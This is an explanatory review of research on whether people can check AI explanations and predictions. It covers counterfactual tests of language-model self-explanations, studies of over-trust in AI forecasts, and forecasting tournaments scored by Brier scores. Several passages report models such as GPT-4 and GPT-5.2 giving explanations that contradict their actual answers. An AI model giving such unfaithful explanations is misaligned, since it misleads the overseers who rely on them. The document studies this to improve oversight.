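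It is also unclear who would use such a check. Once a pathologist has stained a slide and marked the tumour, nobody needs the AI's answer for that patient. The method makes more sense for testing a model on a sample of patients before a hospital relies on it. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *How artificial intelligence can explain its decisions* (2022), Axel Mosig, one of the researchers, hopes to use the method to develop AI that distinguishes tumour subtypes needing different treatments. For that task, the check would provide information that routine staining might not.

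A heat map can also be used to claim that the model based its answer on the highlighted areas. Researchers can test this by altering the image, but not by staining the tissue. The pathology study that found overlooked tumours did so with HIPPO, a method that adds or removes patches of tissue and records whether the model's answer changes. The study found that attention maps, a widely used kind of heat map, often highlight areas that don't directly affect the answer. A map could therefore mark the tumour correctly even if the model reported cancer because of something else in the image.

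### Predicting answers to altered questions

Researchers test language models' explanations of their own answers in much the same way. If a model explains that it answered "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", it is right about penguins, but its explanation did not accurately describe how it answers such questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this test into a measure called counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to altered questions.

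Language models wrote up to ten altered questions for each explanation. Human readers then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and set aside the questions where it didn't. An explanation's precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the answer the reader expected. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision averaged about 80% on yes-or-no questions that required several facts. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca, explaining that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but answered "no" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there.

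The researchers also asked people how plausible each explanation was. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02, where 1 is perfect), so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations any more accurate. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because the study did not measure how well readers would have predicted the answers without an explanation.

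Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added that comparison. They gave 18 models 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from real records about health, employment and income. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. Five other language models acted as readers and predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. If A is the readers' accuracy, the score is

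(A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without).

A reader who improves from 70% to 81% has removed 11 of 30 possible points of error, for a score of 37%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For one model, a perfect reader could have reached only 78%.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers predicted the wrong answer after seeing them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men, which contradicted that explanation.

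### Whether people gain as much as models

All the readers in that study were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation and then with it.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
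| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The gain in accuracy was 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The rise in confidence was much larger, though some of it may come from considering the same question twice. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that applied to the altered question. They sometimes misled people when they contained a vivid but irrelevant detail. One participant reasoned that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

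Language models in the same study seemed to gain far more from explanations, about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. But the models could decline to guess, so part of that gain may come from guessing more often. On questions that people also answered, the model reader's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. High scores from model readers are therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help a human overseer.

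Model readers may not use the explanation they are given. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which model readers predicted the output of programs that sort texts into categories. On several sets of texts, readers who knew only the task and the category names were right more than 70% of the time. The program had got half the test cases wrong, so a reader who always chose the correct category would have scored 50%. The readers were apparently solving the task themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the program. Two explanations of how a program recognised dentists, one listing words like "teeth" and the other words like "professor", led to identical scores. Explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart. Poché and colleagues recommend that such tests include a disproportionate number of cases the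 program got wrong, because those cases show how the program in particular behaves.

An explanation can also help readers predict a model's answers by teaching them about the subject. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested three small models on questions about Wikipedia passages, with another model as the reader. Reasoning written before the answer improved the reader's predictions by 18 to 24 points, compared with only 3 to 4 points for explanations written afterward. Most of the benefit remained when the reader used one model's reasoning to predict a different model's answers. For Llama-3, the gain fell from 24 points to 18, so about three quarters of it had little to do with Llama-3 in particular.

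Mayne and colleagues found something similar when they replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Scores dropped by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's. The tests were too different for either result to refute the other, but neither suggests that self-knowledge accounts for much of what readers learn.

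### An explanation as a set of predictions

Karvonen and colleagues treat an explanation as a claim about what the model would do if the prompt were different. In one case, the model Gemma 3 described a short function that picks random numbers and has two inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that the names had misled it, so renaming the inputs should remove the error. With the names "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

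This explanation is also a checkable prediction. The researchers counted a claimed effect as real if the change moved the error rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved the rate by 15 or less. An investigation with five to fifteen such tests cost one or two dollars. Explanations of this kind consist of predictions that someone can test, so overseers largely don't have to choose between the two. But "The drug builds up in older patients" can't fail such a test, because it doesn't yet include a prediction of what the AI would advise if the facts were different.

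Training models to write better explanations of this kind has had uneven results. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that let a reader predict their answers to altered questions. Some questions contained a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. After training, readers were 35 points better at detecting when a hint had changed the model's answer, but only 2 points better on more general altered questions. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on explanations that experiments had supported. The resulting explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. An overseer who accepted those predictions because they were specific, without testing them, would be no better off than someone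 persuaded by a fluent argument.

The tests also check claims about the AI rather than about the world. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose stated rule is to refuse requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". If the model follows that rule, a reader can predict every refusal and see that the rule is bad. Likewise, a model's explanation could accurately describe its mistaken belief about kidneys and pass every test.

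Even so, such a test could have helped the pharmacist in the dosing example. The AI might have added, "I would withdraw this advice if the hospital already lowered doses for patients with weak kidneys." The pharmacist could test that statement by asking again with that fact included. If the AI withdrew its advice, the pharmacist would know that the advice depends on that fact, and could ask the people who run the ordering software whether it already lowers the doses.

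## People shown an AI's predictions rather than its reasons

An overseer who can't test a prediction must decide whether to trust it, and a dollar figure may be more persuasive than an argument. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) ran a pilot study on how people respond when an AI forecasts the outcomes of their decisions.

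### Predicted returns on loans

The researchers recruited 121 people online, who didn't need to know anything about lending. Each person decided whether to lend to each of 12 applicants taken from the records of Lending Club, a company that let individuals lend to one another. They saw six facts about each applicant, including monthly income, credit score and the interest rate. An AI recommended lending or refusing. It was right about eight applicants, but wrongly recommended lending to two and refusing two others.

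One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw how much weight the AI generally gave to each of the six facts. A third saw the financial outcome the AI expected from lending and from not lending. The approximate figures in the table follow from the paper's overall accuracies.

| What people saw | Accepted when AI right | Accepted when AI wrong | Discrimination | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
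| Recommendation only | about 80% | 62.0% | about 18 points | 65.9% |
| Weights of the six facts | about 82% | 62.5% | about 19 | 66.9% |
| Predicted outcomes | 83.8% | 70.9% | about 13 | 65.5% |

People who saw predicted outcomes accepted wrong advice about nine percentage points more often than people who saw only the recommendation. With some 40 people in each group, that difference could be chance (p = .14). The data are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 2 points to an increase of about 20. A study would need roughly 110 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference. Accuracy hardly changed, because people also accepted more of the right advice. Accepting all 12 recommendations would have given a score of 66.7%, about the same as each group's average.

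Most of the extra acceptance came from predicted losses. When the AI expected lending to lose money and advised against it, people who saw the prediction followed the advice 80.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% for those who saw only the recommendation (p = .08 across the three groups). Predicted gains made little difference. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this, since people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. If the effect is real, it is a problem for oversight, because the most persuasive predictions were the ones that nobody could check after following them. A lender who refuses a loan never learns whether the borrower would have repaid. The researchers couldn't check this either, so they counted a decision as correct if it matched an estimate of which option would pay better.

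Participants could not check any of the predicted outcomes before deciding. They would have had to wait for the loan to end, and they had no records of similar borrowers to consult. They had seen that the AI made mistakes, because it gave wrong advice on one of three practice loans, but during the 12 real decisions they never learned which answers were correct.

The predicted outcomes also added very little to the recommendation. The AI estimates a return for each option and recommends the one with the higher estimate, so its figures support its advice even when it has misjudged the borrower and the advice is wrong. Seeing those figures should therefore leave the odds that the AI is right at 2 to 1. The gap between the two estimates might help if the AI errs more often when the gap is small, but it would then work as a confidence figure rather than a test of the advice.

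The pilot is therefore weak evidence that people over-trust predictions they can't test, and it provides no evidence about testable ones. The pharmacist would be in the lenders' position if she read that at most 15% of Ward 6's older patients would exceed the safety limit and changed the rule for the whole hospital that afternoon, before the prediction could be tested.

### An AI that predicts the person's own choice

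A prediction can affect people even when they don't know what was predicted. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, showed this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about choosing after someone has predicted your choice. They ran four preregistered studies with 1,305 people.

In the main task, Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. According to the instructions, an AI had already predicted their choice, and Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take only Box B. Their choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. No algorithm actually made predictions. In comparison groups, a random device filled Box B.

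| Share who gave up the certain dollar | Random device | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Study 2 (601 people), no contact with the system | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| Study 2, after a chat with the AI or trial draws | 15.3% | 42.0% |

Across the two studies, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% interval 2.45 to 4.70). Naito and Shirado put the cost at 10.7% to 42.9% of earnings, depending on what the AI predicts, compared with always taking both boxes. Compared with the random groups, where about 18% of people also gave up the dollar, the AI groups would have earned roughly 7% to 30% less.

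Giving up the dollar is not necessarily foolish. Someone might treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability a, taking only Box B then seems to be worth 3a dollars, and taking both seems to be worth

1 + 3(1 − a) = 4 − 3a.

Taking only Box B looks better when a is above two thirds. But in Study 2, people in the AI groups thought on average that it would predict them correctly 62 or 63 times out of 100, too low for this reasoning to favour leaving the dollar. People who left it also didn't rate the AI's accuracy significantly higher than people who took it did, so a high opinion of its accuracy apparently wasn't the only reason they gave up the money.

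The effect also appears when a human expert makes the prediction. In the third study, 303 people imagined situations such as interviewing with one company and then deciding whether to accept an interview with another. The first company had already decided whether to hire them, based on a prediction of whether they would look elsewhere. People turned down the free opportunity in 10.6% of cases with no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one, and 36.6% when a human expert had.

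In the fourth study, 201 people saw the prediction and the result after each of five rounds. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. The share taking only Box B fell over the rounds, but 30.6% still did so in the last one, twice the rate in Study 2's random groups. Naito and Shirado somewhat overstate this result when they describe it as an influence that survives five failed predictions in a row. The prediction failed only for people who took Box B alone, and people making their fifth choice had seen at most four results. The random groups in Study 2 also chose only once, so it is unclear how people would have responded to a random device that left the box empty four times.

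Still, some people kept giving up money after the AI had been wrong about them, so seeing a prediction fail does not reliably end its influence. The study also raises a problem for any system that scores predictions. Across both halves, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds because people adapted to its predictions, which never changed. Similarly, doctors on Ward 6 may hesitate to prescribe a second antibiotic if they know that the AI expects at most 5% of patients to need one.

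### Giving up on "I don't know"

A forecast about next month is useful as a test only if the overseer leaves the decision open until then. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*) found that people become much less willing to withhold an answer when an AI offers one.

Every participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. Having the AI available cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in the second.

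The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. In the paid groups, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Experiment 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
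| Experiment 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Experiment 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Experiment 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Experiment 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, people gave correct answers 27.5% of the time on their own and 9.2% with the AI. The share of correct answers would not have fallen if people had used the AI only where they had no idea, so many must have dropped an answer they would otherwise have got right. People with the AI were also far more confident. In the second experiment, the only one of the three that measured confidence, they averaged 75.9 out of 100 without payment, compared with 29.6 for people on their own.

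Paying for accuracy helped a little. People asked for the AI's answer less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment), and their accuracy with the AI rose by five to seven points. But they were still much less willing to decline than people without AI. At the rates for the third experiment's paid groups, an average participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. In the fourth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request, and the results were similar.

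If an AI is usually right, accepting its answer instead of declining would often be sensible, and the experiments don't show whether people would decline more appropriately with such an AI. The AI also answered questions about films rather than making forecasts. Participants could in principle have checked its answers online, but the researchers didn't record whether anyone did. Extending the result to a pharmacist waiting for figures on 31 March is a considerable stretch, though the pharmacist would be similarly tempted to settle the matter early.

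### When an AI's forecasts helped

An earlier experiment had more favourable results. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024) asked 991 people to forecast six numbers for the end of the year, including the dollar's value in roubles and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo. One group's version had instructions based on the habits of unusually accurate forecasters, while the other's had instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. A control group had an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

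People with the well-instructed assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's. People with the biased assistant did just as well, with errors 28% smaller, even though its own forecasts were off by 13% to 471%, compared with 4% to 55% for the well-instructed one.

Much of this surprising result comes from one question, which asked for the computing rate of the Bitcoin network. The number is so large that many people seem to have entered the currency's price instead, and the biased assistant's forecasts were high enough to bring people closer to the true figure. Without that question, errors were 41% smaller with the good assistant and 29% smaller with the biased one, but the researchers calculated this only after seeing the data.

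Participants could type any number, so even a poor forecast could help someone who didn't know whether the answer was in thousands or millions. An overseer who must accept or reject a recommendation gets no such benefit. The experiment measured whether people's forecasts improved, not whether they could tell the AI's good forecasts from its bad ones. Every group had some kind of model, so the experiment also doesn't show how people would have done without one.

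The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the experiment doesn't isolate why the help worked, and discusses it alongside a preliminary pilot, not a replication. In a small study of this kind, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), 77 people forecast events from a prediction market, where traders bet real money on what will happen. Scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 25.

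| | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI models alone | – | 5.5 |

People who used the AI to check their own guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. Asking an AI for its opinion of a guess is very different from checking the guess against facts. Ming reports that these people used the model to support their thinking rather than to challenge it. But the groups were tiny, and Ming sorted people into them afterwards by how they had worked. The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, hardly better than people without it.

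### Asserted, checkable and checked predictions

These experiments all concern predictions, which can reach an overseer in three states. A prediction is only an assertion if the overseer can't test it before deciding. It is checkable if the overseer could test it in time but hasn't yet. It is checked if somebody has already tested it and the overseer sees the result alongside it. For the pharmacist, a forecast about Ward 6 is an assertion until the end of the month. The claim that 35% to 45% of last year's older patients exceeded the limit is checkable today, and it becomes a checked prediction when the screen adds that the true figure was 12%.

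People in studies have mostly received asserted predictions. These include the lenders in Jakubik and colleagues' study and the forecasters in Schoenegger and colleagues' study, who gave their answers more than five weeks before the outcomes. A probability shown beside an answer, as in Cohen and colleagues' puzzles, is also an assertion, because one case can't show whether 85% was the right figure.

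There is less evidence on checkable predictions, and it comes from tasks where a check takes seconds, such as the highlighted maze paths. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) provides another example, from programming. Suppose a programmer wants a function that recognises two lowercase words joined by an underscore. Before displaying any code, the paper's system prompts the programmer to say whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". The programmer answers no, and the system runs the candidate programs and discards those that accept it.

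In a study with 15 programmers, people using this method were significantly more likely to judge the AI's code correctly, and they reported less mental effort. Checking takes very little effort because the programmer only has to know what the program should do, and running it shows what it does. But the software also removes faulty programs before anyone judges them, so some of the improvement may come from better code rather than better judgement. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that the method may fail when users can't tell whether a proposed test is right.

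The best evidence on checked predictions comes from Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. In two experiments, 1,511 people estimated how likely couples were to want another date after speed dating, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. Some saw explanations, some learned after each revision whether the couple had matched, and some got both. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI:

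(initial estimate − final estimate) / (initial estimate − AI's estimate).

A score of 0 means that the person ignored the AI, and 1 means that they adopted its estimate.

Seeing outcomes raised trust in both experiments, while explanations had no reliable effect. Accuracy improved much less. Seeing outcomes reduced people's errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by a non-significant 0.05 in the second. It also raised the share of revisions that went beyond the AI's own estimate from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it from 3.2% to 6.6%. People were especially likely to move away after following the AI and finding that their first guess had been better.

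Ten couples are too few to learn much from. This AI was right 79% of the time, so it would typically be wrong about two of them, and people seem to have given those two errors a lot of weight. People also saw each result only after they had decided about that couple, so it could help only with later decisions, and only by adding to what they knew of the AI's record. The same is true of the results that Naito and Shirado showed after each round.

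None of these experiments tested giving people a recommendation together with a prediction about the same case and the result of checking it, which is what the pharmacist would have if the hospital ran the query first. Jakubik and colleagues' loan task could be adapted to test this. With each recommendation, the AI might predict that at most one in ten past borrowers with a similar score and interest rate had defaulted. One group would see only that prediction, another would also have a button to look up the true share, and a third would see the true share already filled in. The button might have little effect, since most people in Kim and colleagues' study never clicked a link.

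## Forecasting tournaments: what scoring predictions reveals

An overseer who can't test a prediction before deciding can still check how earlier predictions from the same source turned out. Psychologists have collected these track records for human forecasters and found that people who explain world events fluently are often poor at predicting them.

### Experts who explained better than they predicted

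*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He published the results in 2005. A typical question was whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same.

On average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that assumes recent trends will continue, according to *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), a Cato Unbound essay by Tetlock and Dan Gardner. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), an article in The Atlantic, reports that events the experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened 15% of the time, and that more than a quarter of the events they had called sure things failed to happen.

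Qualifications and access to classified information made little difference to accuracy, but style of thinking did. Some experts, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, applied one big idea to everything. They were unusually confident and gave many reasons for one side, using "moreover" more often than "however". Others, whom he called foxes, drew on many sources and often qualified what they said. The hedgehogs did much worse than random guessing would have, while the foxes did modestly better. A smooth, one-sided explanation was therefore a weak sign of poor accuracy, but nobody could have known this without scoring the predictions.

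Everyday expert claims rarely allow such scoring. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on the context. An expert whose prediction fails can also argue that the event almost happened, or will happen later. Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book, reports that experts changed their beliefs too little when results surprised them. Foxes changed theirs by about 59% of the amount their own earlier odds required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

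The study may understate how well experts can forecast. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity, and they had no competition to win, so the study measured their typical performance rather than their best.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a tournament to find out how much better people could do. Five research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events such as a North Korean long-range missile test before a stated date. Because the dates were fixed, forecasters couldn't excuse a wrong forecast by saying the event was merely late.

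The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. Over more than 200 questions, its best method was 60% more accurate than a simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone, and 40% more accurate than the other teams. Its probabilities were on the correct side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts, though that figure includes days close to a deadline, when the answer may have been fairly obvious.

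Training people to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, and having them work in teams or trade in prediction markets added roughly another 10%. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for a similar share of the project's lead. The largest gain, about 35%, came from better ways of combining forecasts. One method moved the group's average further from 50%, because averages tend to be too cautious when each person has only some of the relevant information.

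Each year the project also put its most accurate 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", into elite teams. Their accuracy didn't slip back towards the average the following year, as it should have if they had just been lucky. Some of their continued success may have come from the teams and the flattering title, whose effects Tetlock and colleagues had not yet tested separately.

### How the Brier score punishes false confidence

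IARPA ranked the teams by their Brier scores. If q is the stated probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one forecast is

(q − o)².

Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and it doesn't happen. Both thought it more likely than not, but the first scores 0.81 and the second 0.36.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it fails | Average score if the true chance is 60% |
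|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Forecasting 0.9 instead of 0.6 improves the score by 0.15 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.45 if it doesn't, so the bolder forecast improves the average score only for events that happen more than 75% of the time. A forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely but says 90% can expect a worse score than one who says 50%.

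More generally, if the forecaster believes the chance is p, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term is luck, which the forecaster can't change. The first is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome isn't proper, because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects to be off by 0.48 if they forecast 60%, but by only 0.40 if they forecast 100%.

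A calibrated forecaster may still be useless. If 10% of a ward's patients need a second antibiotic, an AI that gives every patient a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.09, but it doesn't help the doctor decide which patients to watch. The low score mostly reflects an easy question, so Brier scores are informative only when forecasters have answered the same questions or the analysis adjusts for the difficulty of the questions.

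### How many predictions it takes

An honest forecaster who says 90% should be wrong one time in ten, so one failure proves little. Suppose an overseer wants to distinguish this person from someone who says 90% and is right only 80% of the time. The overseer accepts a 5% risk of wrongly accusing the honest forecaster and wants an 80% chance of catching the overconfident one. The usual approximation for the number of resolved predictions is

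n = [(1.645√(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842√(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69,

where 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 70 predictions, the overseer could reject the claim of 90% after 12 or more failures. An honest forecaster would have that many about 4.5% of the time, and the overconfident one about 77% of the time, slightly under the target because failures come in whole numbers. If the overconfident forecaster were right 85% of the time, the overseer would need about 250 predictions.

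An AI that gave the pharmacist four 90% predictions a month would take almost a year and a half to reach 70. The formula also assumes that predictions fail independently. Four predictions about one ward in one month might easily fail together, and then the overseer would need more than 70. If the supplier replaced the AI with a new version in the meantime, the old record might no longer apply.

Rare failures take much longer to rule out. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, an overseer needs enough trials without a failure that a system failing once in 1,000 would get through them only 5% of the time:

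(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 2,995.

A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. The system must also be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 10,000 trials has about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure.

Checking one recommendation can take far less work than judging the forecaster. In the dosing example, a single query of last year's laboratory records was enough to strengthen or undermine the advice. But the rates in that example, for how often such predictions prove correct when the answer is right and when it is wrong, were assumed. A hospital would need a record of past cases to know the real ones.

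### What a written rationale reveals

A track record takes a long time to build, so it would help if overseers could judge a forecast by the reasons given for it. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The better forecasters wrote longer comments, expressed more uncertainty, quoted outside sources more often and referred more to past events. Programs given only the comments could identify a person's group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the programs used all of a person's comments, and an overseer often has just one.

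*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also looked at single forecasts. GPT-4o rated the written rationales for 55,463 Good Judgment Project forecasts on 60 features, such as using statistics or oversimplifying. A statistical model combined these ratings into one quality score for each rationale. Some rationales also had usefulness ratings from other forecasters. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

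| | Single forecasts | Forecasters' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score, all rationales | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Quality score, rationales that people rated | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| People's ratings of the same rationales | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Quality score, later study | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| People's ratings, later study | 0.19 | 0.33 |

A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation is low partly because of luck, which limits any attempt to judge a single forecast. In a separate comparison, the quality score (0.16) predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season did (0.13). The previous season's accuracy was clearly the better predictor of accuracy over a whole season, at 0.70 compared with 0.55 for the quality score.

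In the Good Judgment Project, people tended to rate longer rationales higher. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with a measure of length, but that measure had almost no relationship with forecast accuracy. They paid little attention to extreme confidence, the strongest warning sign in the researchers' analysis. The quality score was also better at identifying bad rationales than excellent ones. Forecasts whose rationales scored in the lowest ninth had Brier scores 0.13 worse than the crowd's, but above the bottom third, forecasts with better rationales were only slightly more accurate.

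GPT-4o saw the probability along with the rationale, while the raters in the Good Judgment Project saw only the rationale, so some of GPT-4o's advantage over them may come from seeing the probability. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the wording of rationales was less useful for predicting events than how extreme the probability was and how far it lay from the group's average. In the later study in the table, people's ratings were slightly better than the quality score for single forecasts.

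People wrote all these rationales. The warning signs that Karvetski and colleagues found may be much weaker in explanations from language models, which can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

### Accountable for reasons or for results

In the tournament's last season, the Good Judgment Project tested whether people forecast better when others judge their reasoning or their results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly divided 1,850 forecasters into three main groups and gave them all the same training (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, 2017). The forecasters could each answer up to 137 questions over ten months.

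One group received scores only for accuracy, a second only for process, and a third for both, weighted equally. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of the forecaster's written reasons.

| Scored for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Comments that led a reader to update |
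|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

(These Brier scores add the squared errors for every possible answer, so they run from 0 to 2, and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.)

People who had to give good reasons became more persuasive but forecast less accurately than people who answered for results. The two groups were about equally accurate on early questions and differed only on later ones, which fits the researchers' idea that forecasters who answer for results are freer to abandon advice that isn't working. The difference was small when measured for individuals rather than group averages (p < .05), and it disappeared when the researchers scored forecasts by their simple distance from the outcome.

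The extra persuasion did no harm here. When readers changed their forecasts, they moved in the right direction 85% of the time, and updates helped them about as much whichever group had written the comment. The process group's comments therefore helped more readers, even though the group's own forecasts were worse. These readers had already forecast the same questions themselves, which may have protected them from bad arguments.

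Training an AI on people's ratings of its explanations is somewhat like scoring it for process. The parallel is loose, but the experiment suggests that also scoring the AI for accuracy would make its explanations only slightly less persuasive.

### Four months of argument about human extinction

Scoring and persuasion are both much harder when the disputed event is decades away. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. Participants could earn money for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

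The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had substantially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their existing opinions, which is easier when nobody will score the forecast for decades. In support of this, people who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

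The format may also be to blame. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled usually waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details in the meantime. Another thought written threads were a poor way to discuss such complex subjects. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. This exchange of arguments failed to settle the dispute, but people who could question each other face to face might have got further.

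By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they did not beat simple rules that predicted no change or a continuing trend.

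| | Superforecasters | Experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that AI reached on three benchmarks | 7% to 20% likely | 21% to 44% likely | Reached |
| AI performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% likely | 8.6% likely | Achieved |
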